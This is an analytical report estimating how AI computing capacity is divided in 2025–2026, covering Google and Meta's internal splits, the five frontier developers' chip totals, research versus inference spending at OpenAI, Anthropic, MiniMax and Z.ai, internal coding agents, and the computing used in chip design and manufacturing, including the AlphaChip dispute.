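The division can change quickly. Ashkenazi described "moving that capacity to where it's needed" and said that demand for Google Cloud had exceeded supply for several quarters. Moving capacity is easier because Google's internal work runs mostly on its own TPUs. Google Cloud's revenue then rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.71 billion, while revenue from search and related advertising rose 12% to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google could therefore have immediately rented out any chip it keeps for DeepMind.

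### How Meta divides its chips

Meta has no cloud business on Google's scale, so the main question is how its chips are split between Meta Superintelligence Labs and the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 1.72 million were running. It attributes 33 to 80% of the running capacity to the lab, with a median slightly above half. Adding about 91,000 H100-equivalents that Meta may have rented from cloud companies brings the lab's total to about 1.0 million, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

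Meta has never published the split between recommender systems and its AI laboratory. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", but the laboratory could still have received most of the AI spending, because capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI, 30% went to other things, and the core business took 51% in all. The non-AI spending belongs to the core business, which leaves only 21% of the total for recommender systems. That is 30% of the AI spending, and the laboratory could have received the other 70%.

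Outside estimates cluster around the middle of Epoch AI's range, which Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast estimated that 50 to 60% of Meta's chips were used for recommender systems, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the chips Meta added that year went to its AI laboratory. Later in 2025, Meta hired many AI researchers at great expense, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". This would have raised the laboratory's share by an unknown amount.

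The table sets out the inputs for both companies.

| Input, end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: chips owned | 4.98 million H100-equivalents | 4.25–5.85 million | Estimate from chip sales |
| Google: part in operation | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed installation delay |
| Google: cloud's part | 50% | 45–55% | Company statement |
| Google: Gemini's part of cloud | 35% | 20–61% | Guess, from rivals' size |
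| Google: DeepMind's part of the rest | 57% | 40–81% | Guess |
| Meta: chips owned | 2.31 million H100-equivalents | 1.87–2.84 million | Estimate from chip sales |
| Meta: part in operation | 74% | 62–91% | Assumed installation delay |
| Meta: laboratory's part | about 51% | 33–80% | Guess |
| Meta: rented chips | 91,000 H100-equivalents | 0–279,000 | Guess from reported contracts |

### The five developers together

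The five medians add up to 6.15 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 (millions) | End of 2025 (millions) | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
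| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements, satellite images |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.15 | | |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is small and uncertain, since DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI almost certainly had more than Anthropic.

If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and the five developers had 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, 12 million were running, and the developers had about 5.7 million, or 47%. This second estimate uses the low end of the operating fractions for Google and Meta, because a longer delay also means that they had fewer chips in operation. Without that adjustment, the developers' share would be 51%.

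This supports Epoch AI's judgement that the five probably used less than half, even with the uncertainty about each developer. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total has a 90% interval of very roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million, or 33 to 47% of 16 million. A figure slightly above half is still possible if DeepMind and Meta's laboratory both received far more of their parents' chips than the medians imply. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and any chips they use for this that the estimates leave out might add as much as another 5% of the world total.

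### What recommender systems compute

When someone opens Instagram, it could show them any of many millions of posts. A small, fast model first reduces these to perhaps a thousand by comparing a list of numbers that describes the user with a similar list for each post. A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to watch each remaining post to the end, like it, share it or hide it. The system combines these probabilities into a score for each post and shows the highest-scoring ones. It repeats much of this work as the user scrolls.

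Advertisements go through a similar process, but their score is roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability that the user does what the advertiser is paying for. If one advertiser bids $20 for a sale and the model predicts a 0.1% chance of one, showing the advertisement is worth 2 cents. A competing $5 bid with a 0.6% chance of a sale is worth 3 cents, so it wins.

Better predictions raise an advertising platform's income even when it shows the same number of ads. Suppose two advertisers each pay $10 per sale, and a crude model predicts that every user has a 1% chance of buying from each. Each ad shown then earns 10 cents on average. A better model predicts that one user has a 1.5% chance of buying from the first advertiser and a 0.5% chance of buying from the second, and the reverse for another user. The platform can then show each user the better match and earn an average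 of 15 cents per ad. A larger model can use more of a user's history and detect finer patterns, though each increase in size usually brings a smaller improvement than the last.

For a company of Meta's size, small improvements can pay for many chips. Its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, so a 1% gain is worth $2 billion. At $1.34 an hour, the median price that Epoch AI uses for Meta's rented chips, $2 billion would rent about 170,000 H100-equivalents for a year. According to Epoch AI, Meta attributed to its recommendations much of a 5% yearly rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise for video on Instagram, though these are gains in time spent and not directly in revenue.

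Meta says that its systems make trillions of recommendations a day and that it trains the large models behind them on thousands of GPUs. These models use the transformer, the same design as chatbot models. By a rough calculation, making the recommendations could take far more chips than training the models. If Meta makes 3 trillion recommendations a day, and the large model scores 100 candidates for each one at 10 billion operations per candidate, the total is 3 × 10^24 operations a day, or the output of about 17,500 H100s at full rated speed. Recommender systems spend much of their time fetching data from memory, and at 10% of rated speed they would need 175,000. The 3 trillion is a loose reading of "trillions", and the other inputs are assumptions. But the result would grow tenfold if Meta scored ten times as many candidates or used a model ten times as large, so the 0.8 million H100-equivalents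 that the median split leaves for recommender systems are plausible.

Google publishes less about the size of its recommender systems, but YouTube's short videos alone average over 200 billion views a day, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). For two years Google has also launched Gemini models in search advertising almost every month, to work out what users mean and match them with advertisements. When DeepMind trains a model that later helps to rank advertisements, the training counts as research and the ranking as advertising, but outsiders estimating from chips cannot cleanly separate the two.

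Under the median splits, about 0.8 million H100-equivalents remain for Meta's recommender systems and 0.7 million for Google's other internal work, much of which is probably advertising and recommendation. The two companies therefore use up to 1.5 million for these purposes, about a tenth of the world's running AI chips. The worldwide total must be larger, since online shops and other social networks also run recommender systems, but no comparable estimate exists for them.

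Most of these chips could do AI research instead. Meta's are mainly the kind of Nvidia and AMD chips that developers use to train language models. Meta keeps them running recommender systems because of the income this brings in, which also helps pay for the chips in its laboratory.

### The remaining chips

If 16 million H100-equivalents are running, the five developers and the internal work of Google and Meta use about 7.7 million of them, which leaves about 8.3 million, more than half of the total, unaccounted for. If installation takes two quarters, about 5 million are unaccounted for.

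Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models may have used up to 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models, but Epoch AI has no estimate for either. Smaller developers rent chips too. Reflection AI, a start-up, agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month, enough to rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents at the price Google is paying SpaceX. Dozens of companies renting that many would account for only a quarter of the gap at most.

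Chinese companies account for another part of the remainder. Epoch AI has so far covered only American developers, because its researchers know that industry better. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But revenue is a poor guide to their compute, because some give their models away or earn money from the models indirectly through advertising and cloud services.

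Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. A bank or a software company can run such a model on chips rented from any cloud provider, without paying the model's developer. No estimate of developers' use includes this computing. Epoch AI lists running open-weight models among the likely uses of the remaining chips and thinks demand for it may be rising fast. It also lists models that generate images, video and sound, and models for biology and robotics.

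Public science has a small share by comparison. The El Capitan supercomputer has about 0.3% of the world's running total, and it spends much of its time on physics simulations that need more precise numbers than AI does.

Smaller developers, Chinese laboratories and universities certainly use some of the remaining chips to improve AI. Other chips are idle between jobs or have no customer yet. The remaining chips are the largest single block of AI computing, and the least is known about them because nobody has published a count that separates these uses.

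### How fast the developers' part is growing

The five developers' combined capacity rose from 1.46 million to 6.15 million H100-equivalents during 2025, a 4.2-fold increase, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, the developers' share of the world's running chips rose from about 27% to 38%. With spending-based estimates for OpenAI at both dates, the rise is smaller, from about 30% to 38%. OpenAI and Anthropic grew fastest. Their combined share rose from 11% to 18%, based on the power-based figures.

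Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

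The amount of computing a dollar buys depends on chip rental prices, which change. If a dollar bought as much computing at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 10 million H100-equivalents, or 24% of the world's running chips. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, partly because these two companies were buying so much. If they paid 30% more for everything, their share would hardly rise. Newer chips provide more computing for the money, and long contracts protect the companies from some of the price increase, so a modest rise in their share is more likely than none.

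Part of the growth also comes from other frontier developers. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI lost the same number, so the five developers' total did not change. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. About 1.1 million of them remained for SpaceXAI, but SpaceX now rents some of those to Google, which leaves SpaceXAI with fewer.

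Developers cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI considers two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, their growth would slow to about the world's rate unless chip production sped up. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Even with cheaper chips, that spending would have to more than double every year for developers to keep quadrupling their compute.

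## How AI companies divide their computing between research and customers

The five frontier developers had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which they used both for research and to serve customers. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips, so almost all the evidence is financial. It comes from press reports of leaked accounts and from the documents companies must publish before selling shares to the public. There is enough of this evidence to use for two of the frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

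In the table, the research share is research compute as a percentage of research and inference compute together, measured in dollars.

| Company and period | Research | Inference | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Leaked investor documents and one assumption |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Rough division of a reported total |
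| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports of late-year projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than $4.5 billion | less than $3.0 billion | more than half, probably over two-thirds | Share-sale filing |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Share-sale prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Share-sale prospectus |

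### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw, put the year's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was amortising the research compute, which means spreading its cost over several years of accounts, so the $1 billion was only one year's portion of the bill. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which makes the full bill $2 billion. Epoch AI counts training and research together because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them, and their combined share of the spending is 74%. That share would be 77% if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, or 69% if the $1 billion was the whole bill, so the assumption doesn't matter much.

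The documents' figures for 2024 include a forecast for the last quarter, but they still look about right, since OpenAI took in around $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would have used about half of that revenue, which Epoch AI finds plausible.

A larger gap is that OpenAI's figures for 2024 presumably leave out the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Epoch AI thinks this computing may have cost less than OpenAI's own inference, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. Research took 64% of all the computing devoted to OpenAI's models if Microsoft spent $1 billion running them, and 58% if Microsoft spent as much as OpenAI did on inference.

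In 2025 OpenAI split its $16.3 billion of compute spending roughly evenly between research and inference, at about $8 billion each. This split is less certain than the one for 2024, but OpenAI's accounts allow a check. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. With an even split, inference would have cost 62 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 49 cents in 2024. If the ratio had stayed at 49 cents, inference would have cost $6.4 billion and research would have taken 61% of the total. A research share between 50 and 60% is therefore consistent with the accounts. Even at 50%, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by about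 60% in a year, while research's share of the total fell.

### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025

The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and Epoch AI counts all of it as research compute. The $2.7 billion for inference is calculated from the gross margin of 40% in the same report. That margin means the direct costs of serving customers took 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion of a projected $4.5 billion. Direct costs can include payment fees and customer support, so Anthropic may have spent less than that on inference.

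Anthropic's later share-sale filing gives two ways to test these leaks. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies, puts 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, within 2% of the projection. It also puts compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. Anthropic would have had to spend another $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI's two figures add up to. That total is credible, because Anthropic averaged about $1.5 billion a quarter over those nine months and spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The division still depends on one leaked number and one leaked ratio.

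Epoch AI could take MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending on computing for research and for customers from published accounts. The two companies had few customers to serve. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in nine months, and Z.ai had $27 million in six. Z.ai's 95% research share counts only fees to outside suppliers as research spending, although the company also owns some machines. Z.ai's accounts also leave out the inference that other firms run on its open-weight models.

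Epoch AI's breakdown lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, but a later Epoch AI analysis lists $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, which also include the last quarter of 2024. Either the two figures cover different accounting lines or one of them is wrong. If a fifth of the research spending belonged to that extra quarter, MiniMax's research share would be 75%.

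### Anthropic's share-sale filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, on 26 October. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that money went to research and development, and that less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

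Research and development spending in the filing was $9.74 billion for the same six months, according to a chart in R&D World. This figure overlaps with compute and infrastructure by at least $1.7 billion, because the two add up to $18.7 billion and Anthropic's operating expenses were only $17.0 billion. That total is based on the half-year operating loss of $693 million that Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The compute and infrastructure figure seems to group costs by what Anthropic bought, and the research and development figure by purpose, so the latter would include researchers' pay.

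The filing discloses the size of the compute bill but not the exact share that went to research. If everything except serving customers was research, research took more than two-thirds of the bill, or over $6 billion. Some computing may have been neither, such as free use of Claude or Claude's work for Anthropic's own sales and finance staff. If there was a lot of that, the research share could be as low as just over half.

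Less than a third of $8.945 billion is under $3 billion, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. In 2025 the figure was 60 cents by Epoch AI's method. Anthropic did become more efficient, with revenue per dollar of total compute rising from about 67 cents in 2025 to $1.82 in the first half of 2026. But part of the difference may come from definitions, because gross margin includes costs other than compute, so it is risky to read the table's 2025 and 2026 rows as a trend.

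The filing also shows that outside estimates can be far off. Before Anthropic published it, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that margin implies direct costs of $6.5 billion for serving customers. But Anthropic's whole compute bill for the quarter was $5.6 billion, as Forlini reports, and most of the half-year's compute went to research.

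Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure expense rose 77% from the second quarter, to $9.863 billion, while revenue rose 47%, so this expense went from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of the quarter's operating expenses, which totaled $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About $5.0 billion of the compute expense came from short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones.

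Anthropic's spending therefore grew faster than its computing. If short-term compute cost 50% more per unit than long-term compute, and Anthropic had none of it in the second quarter, the third quarter's $9.9 billion bought only as much computing as $8.2 billion would have at long-term prices. Anthropic's computing would then have grown by 47%, while its spending grew by 77%.

Whether the research share rose or fell in the third quarter depends on who used the short-term compute. Anthropic says it buys such compute "during periods of high demand", which suggests that customers needed it. If customers used all of it, research accounted for less than half of the quarter's spending. But if serving customers still cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue, or $3.1 billion in total, research could have accounted for up to 69%. The type of contract doesn't show what a chip was used for, because a company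 can move its customers onto long-term chips and run its experiments on the expensive short-term ones.

The amendment also lists about $895.4 billion in commitments to future spending by Anthropic, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The October filing had left this total blank. Cape Fear Advisors report that about $69.8 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is 77% more than a year of compute spending at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can use the contracted capacity for either research or customers.

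### Final training runs and everything else

Most research compute goes to work that never reaches a customer directly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI (about $480 million of $5 billion), 22.6% at MiniMax (about $32 million of $141 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai (about $27 million of $216 million). They compare each company's spending over a year with the models it released over a year starting one quarter later, because companies spend the money some months before a release.

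For most models, Denain and Wu start from the number of operations in the training run and convert it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP; this calculation uses 2 × 10^25. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 25% utilisation it does about 247 trillion per second, or 8.9 × 10^17 in an hour (3,600 seconds). The training run would then need 22.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $45 million at $2 per chip-hour.

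Denain and Wu let utilisation vary from about 15 to 35% and the price from about $1.50 to $3, so their estimated cost for GPT-4o ranges from $24 million to $112 million before accounting for uncertainty about the FLOP. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price because it is largely inference and uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5 to 20% in the body of the article and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make this stage about three times as expensive. They repeat the whole calculation 50,000 times with random inputs. Each time, they apply one price and one utilisation to every model, because they assume these depend mostly on the market and the period. If the errors for different models could cancel out, the final range would be too narrow.

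For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used than about the number of FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Running 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $370 million. GPT-4.5 therefore accounts for most of the $480 million, and OpenAI's 10% depends heavily on the size and running time of one cluster.

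MiniMax's higher share for final training runs also depends on a single product, the video model Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, though this is slightly too low because the total still includes the research behind them. The differences between the three companies may not mean much, but final training runs took well under half of research compute at all three.

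The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the company never releases. Before a large run, developers also do smaller "derisking" runs to check that the design will work. A team that tests 100 ideas, each with 1% of the final run's compute, uses as much compute on the tests as on the final run.

A company that can learn from others' results should be able to skip some of this. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's higher share fits this, and that Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai also trails the leading developers, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

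These percentages measure spending, and the shares of operations would be different. Chips used for experiments spend more time idle, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs or decide what to run next. If final runs account for 10% of spending at 35% utilisation, and everything else accounts for 90% at 15%, final runs perform about 21% of the operations.

The same problem affects the split between research and customers, but it is unclear which side's share it overstates. Chips used for experiments sit idle between jobs, while chips running inference for customers often wait for data from memory. If research takes 60% of the money and both uses reach the same utilisation, research also accounts for 60% of the operations. Its share rises to 75% if utilisation is 20% for research and 10% for inference, and falls to 43% if those two figures are reversed.

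### AI agents inside the companies

An agent that writes code for an OpenAI researcher uses the same kind of computing as one that writes code for a customer. Until recently, there was too little of this internal use to affect the split between research and customers. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These figures are based on the API prices that outside developers pay. The agents' total running time exceeded the hours worked by the research staff in June, and was 3.1 times those hours by mid-August.

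Epoch AI fitted trend lines to this spending and found in October 2026 that it had recently been doubling roughly every month. The growth was uneven. The programmer Simon Willison read OpenAI's chart as showing that spending for the median researcher was about $150 a day in June and most of July, then rose steeply to $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the rise began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the monthly doubling reflects a single new model, and spending may not keep growing at that rate.

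OpenAI has not disclosed the total cost of running its researchers' agents, but it can be roughly estimated. If 1,000 researchers use an average of $3,000 a day, which is plausible given how much the heaviest users spend, the total is $1.1 billion a year at API prices. If the computing costs OpenAI half of what it charges, the agents cost about $550 million a year to run, or 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Four more monthly doublings, from mid-August to mid-December, would raise this to $8.8 billion a year, or 18%. At the same pace, the agents would need the whole $50 billion by about March 2027, so the doubling has to slow down soon.

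Whether agents' computing counts as research or inference starts to matter at that size. Suppose customers use half of OpenAI's compute. If agents use 1% of the total, the research share is 50% when their computing counts as research and 49% when it counts as inference. If agents use 18%, the research share is 50% or 32%. A company that measures inference by the requests its servers handle would report the lower figure. Allocating costs by department would give the higher figure, as would sorting computing by purpose. Future disclosures will be hard to compare unless companies explain which method they use.

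These agents seem to be working on research. OpenAI sorted their output by type of task and found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny part. "Researcher" in these figures, though, also includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

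The agents also increase demand for other research compute. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more compute than in 2025. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

In August, OpenAI showed how easily compute moves from one research project to another. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17%. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. This implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and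 that nearly all the chips stayed in research.

### Consumers and businesses

None of the splits above divides inference between consumers and businesses, but Anthropic's revenue is a rough guide. According to Sacra, 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use and 21% from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use are mostly businesses and software developers, but some subscriptions are for teams and companies. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. PitchBook had earlier estimated that businesses provided 80%.

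The split in computing could differ considerably from the split in revenue. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so a heavy user can get far more computing than the same money would buy at usage rates. If a dollar of subscription revenue took twice as much computing as a dollar of usage revenue, subscriptions would account for 35% of Anthropic's inference for paying customers. Anthropic spent at most $3 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. On that assumption, up to about $1 billion would have gone to serving subscribers and up to about $2 billion to serving customers who pay by use.

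Revenue is an even poorer guide for OpenAI. Sacra counted more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users as of August 2026, and the service has a free version. Free users take up computing but bring in advertising money at most, so consumers probably account for a larger share of OpenAI's inference than of its revenue.

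## Computing used to design and manufacture chips

AI developers do most of their research on AI chips. The companies that design and make those chips also need a lot of computing, but most of it runs on ordinary servers, and nobody publishes a total. Four stages of chip design and manufacturing use computers heavily.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and verification | Code describing the circuits, test programs, a reference with the right answers | A list of mismatches, or a proof that a rule always holds | Seconds to days per job, repeated for years |
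| Placing and wiring | The code and a library of small standard circuits | A layout with the position of every part and wire | Hours to days per run, with many runs |
| Calculating masks | The finished layout and a model of how light prints it | The patterns for the masks | 30 million processor-hours or more per chip |
| Factory control | Readings from machines and measurements of wafers | New machine settings and warnings | All day, every day |

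Engineers describe a chip in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which sets out what each circuit calculates and stores on every tick of the chip's clock. A simulator runs this code one tick at a time, and other software compares the results with the reference. This is slow. A simulator running at 1,000 ticks a second would need 23 days to cover one second of a 2-gigahertz chip's operation. Each tick depends on the one before, so engineers can't easily spread the job across the thousands of parallel circuits in an AI chip. Nvidia still uses ordinary processors for simulation, for parts of layout and for formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a design can never break a given rule.

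Verification is the longest stage of design, according to Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (DeepLearning.AI, *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, 2026). One reason is that faults can stay hidden. Wang, Li and colleagues (*AIChipBench*, 2026) built a small circuit for running a language model and deliberately gave it a fault. Its stored data were wrong from the second step, but it still chose the first five words correctly, so a test that stopped there would have missed the fault. Fixing a fault in a manufactured chip may require new masks, and a set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026).

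A chip factory uses light to print the pattern for each layer of a chip onto a silicon wafer from a plate called a mask. The shapes in the pattern are now so small that even a $300 million printing machine cannot form a sharp image of them, as Nvidia's Vivek Singh told Data Center Dynamics. Computational lithography software therefore calculates a distorted pattern whose blurred image comes out in the right shape. Nvidia says this takes 30 million or more hours of processor time for a typical set of masks, enough to occupy 100,000 processors for 12 and a half days.

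Once production starts, factory computers use measurements from finished wafers to adjust the machines for the next ones. Intel keeps dedicated data centres beside its factories for this, because an interruption can stop production.

### A bounded estimate of the total

Intel has published more about the computers it uses to design chips than any other large chip maker. Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*, count more than 464,000 servers in data centres with a capacity of 133 megawatts. About 439,000 of these were for chip design in 2024. They had 5.9 million cores, the parts of a processor that each run their own program, and handled 308 million jobs a week. If every server draws the same power, the design servers account for about 126 of the 133 megawatts, or 21 watts per core. Intel had 610,000 design cores in 2013 (AIwire, *Inside Intel's 610K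 Core EDA System*, 2013), so the number grew almost tenfold in 11 years.

Other companies disclose much less. Arm owns tens of thousands of cores for simulation and rents more from cloud companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes design jobs at Nvidia that can span tens of thousands of cores, but gives no figure for Nvidia's whole fleet. If Intel has between a tenth and a quarter of the world's design computing, which is probably close to its share of the industry's research spending, then the world has 1.8 to 4.4 million design servers, with a capacity of 0.5 to 1.3 gigawatts.

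Sales of chip design software offer a rough check. The industry sells roughly $20 billion of software a year. If chip designers spend between 25 cents and a dollar on computing for each dollar of software, they spend $5 to $20 billion a year on computing. At 2 cents per core-hour, that would buy 29 to 114 million cores running all year, which would draw 0.6 to 2.4 gigawatts. The top of this range is probably too high, since few companies are likely to spend as much on servers as on such expensive software.

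Nvidia says lithography takes tens of billions of CPU hours a year at the most advanced factories. Whether it means hours on whole processors or on single cores is unclear, but another Nvidia figure suggests cores. The company compares its own product with 40,000 servers. If each has 64 cores, those servers would supply 22 billion core-hours a year, but only 0.35 billion server-hours. A total of 20 to 90 billion core-hours would keep 2 to 10 million cores busy all year. If Nvidia meant whole processors, the power would be roughly ten times as high as in the table below.

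Factory control seems to need the least computing. Subtracting Intel's design servers from its total leaves about 25,000 servers for factories, offices and everything else. Even 10 to 20 times that number would draw 0.07 to 0.14 gigawatts, although this estimate excludes the computers built into factory machines.

| Part | Basis | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Design, from server fleets | Intel's design fleet × 4 to 10 | 0.5–1.3 GW |
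| Design, from software sales | $5–20 billion at 2 cents per core-hour | 0.6–2.4 GW |
| Masks | 20–90 billion core-hours a year | 0.05–0.2 GW |
| Factory control | Intel's other servers × 10 to 20 | 0.07–0.14 GW |
| Total, using the lowest and highest design figures | | 0.6–2.8 GW |

The total counts some mask calculations twice, because Intel's design fleet also does these for its own factories.

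The five frontier developers had 6.15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would draw about 7 gigawatts. If half of that went to AI research, research used 3.5 gigawatts, and computing for chip design and manufacturing used 17 to 80% as much power. Measured by rated 8-bit speed, which favours AI chips, computing for chips would be only about 1 to 3% of AI research compute, using the speed assumed earlier for ordinary servers.

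The proportion is falling quickly. Krishnapura and colleagues expect Intel's need for computing to grow by at least 30 to 40% a year, while the five developers' capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. If AI research compute triples in 2026 and computing for chips grows by 35%, the proportion will fall to between 8 and 36%. Much of the computing for chips is used on chips for phones, cars and other products unrelated to AI research.

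### AlphaChip and the dispute over its evidence

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to use AI in chip design. It places a chip's large components, such as memories, whose positions affect how long the wires between them must be. Google trained it to place them one at a time, rewarding layouts with short, uncrowded wires. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers reported training it on 20 blocks of the company's TPUs and testing it on five others. They said it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. They also claimed it could save thousands of hours of human effort for each TPU generation. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google later used AlphaChip for its Axion processors.

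Outsiders couldn't repeat the test, because the TPU designs are secret. Andrew Kahng, Chung-Kuan Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tried it on public designs in 2023. They found that in most cases it did worse than human experts and worse than simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements (covered in Communications of the ACM). Google's researchers objected that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier chips, used far less computing and stopped too soon.

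The San Diego group then ran a new comparison that took these objections into account and measured the finished wires. On three public designs, its copy of AlphaChip needed 9 to 44% more wire than a commercial tool. It beat the human layout on one of the three, by less than 1%. Google had not published results on public designs by 2026. One prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, but the San Diego measurements don't depend on his claims. In late 2024, experts quoted in Communications of the ACM were still asking for proof that AlphaChip even equals the commercial tools.

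Google's use of AlphaChip on real chips shows that it works well enough for production. The public evidence doesn't show that it beats existing software or give any reason to think it has sped up AI.

### Other tools and their results

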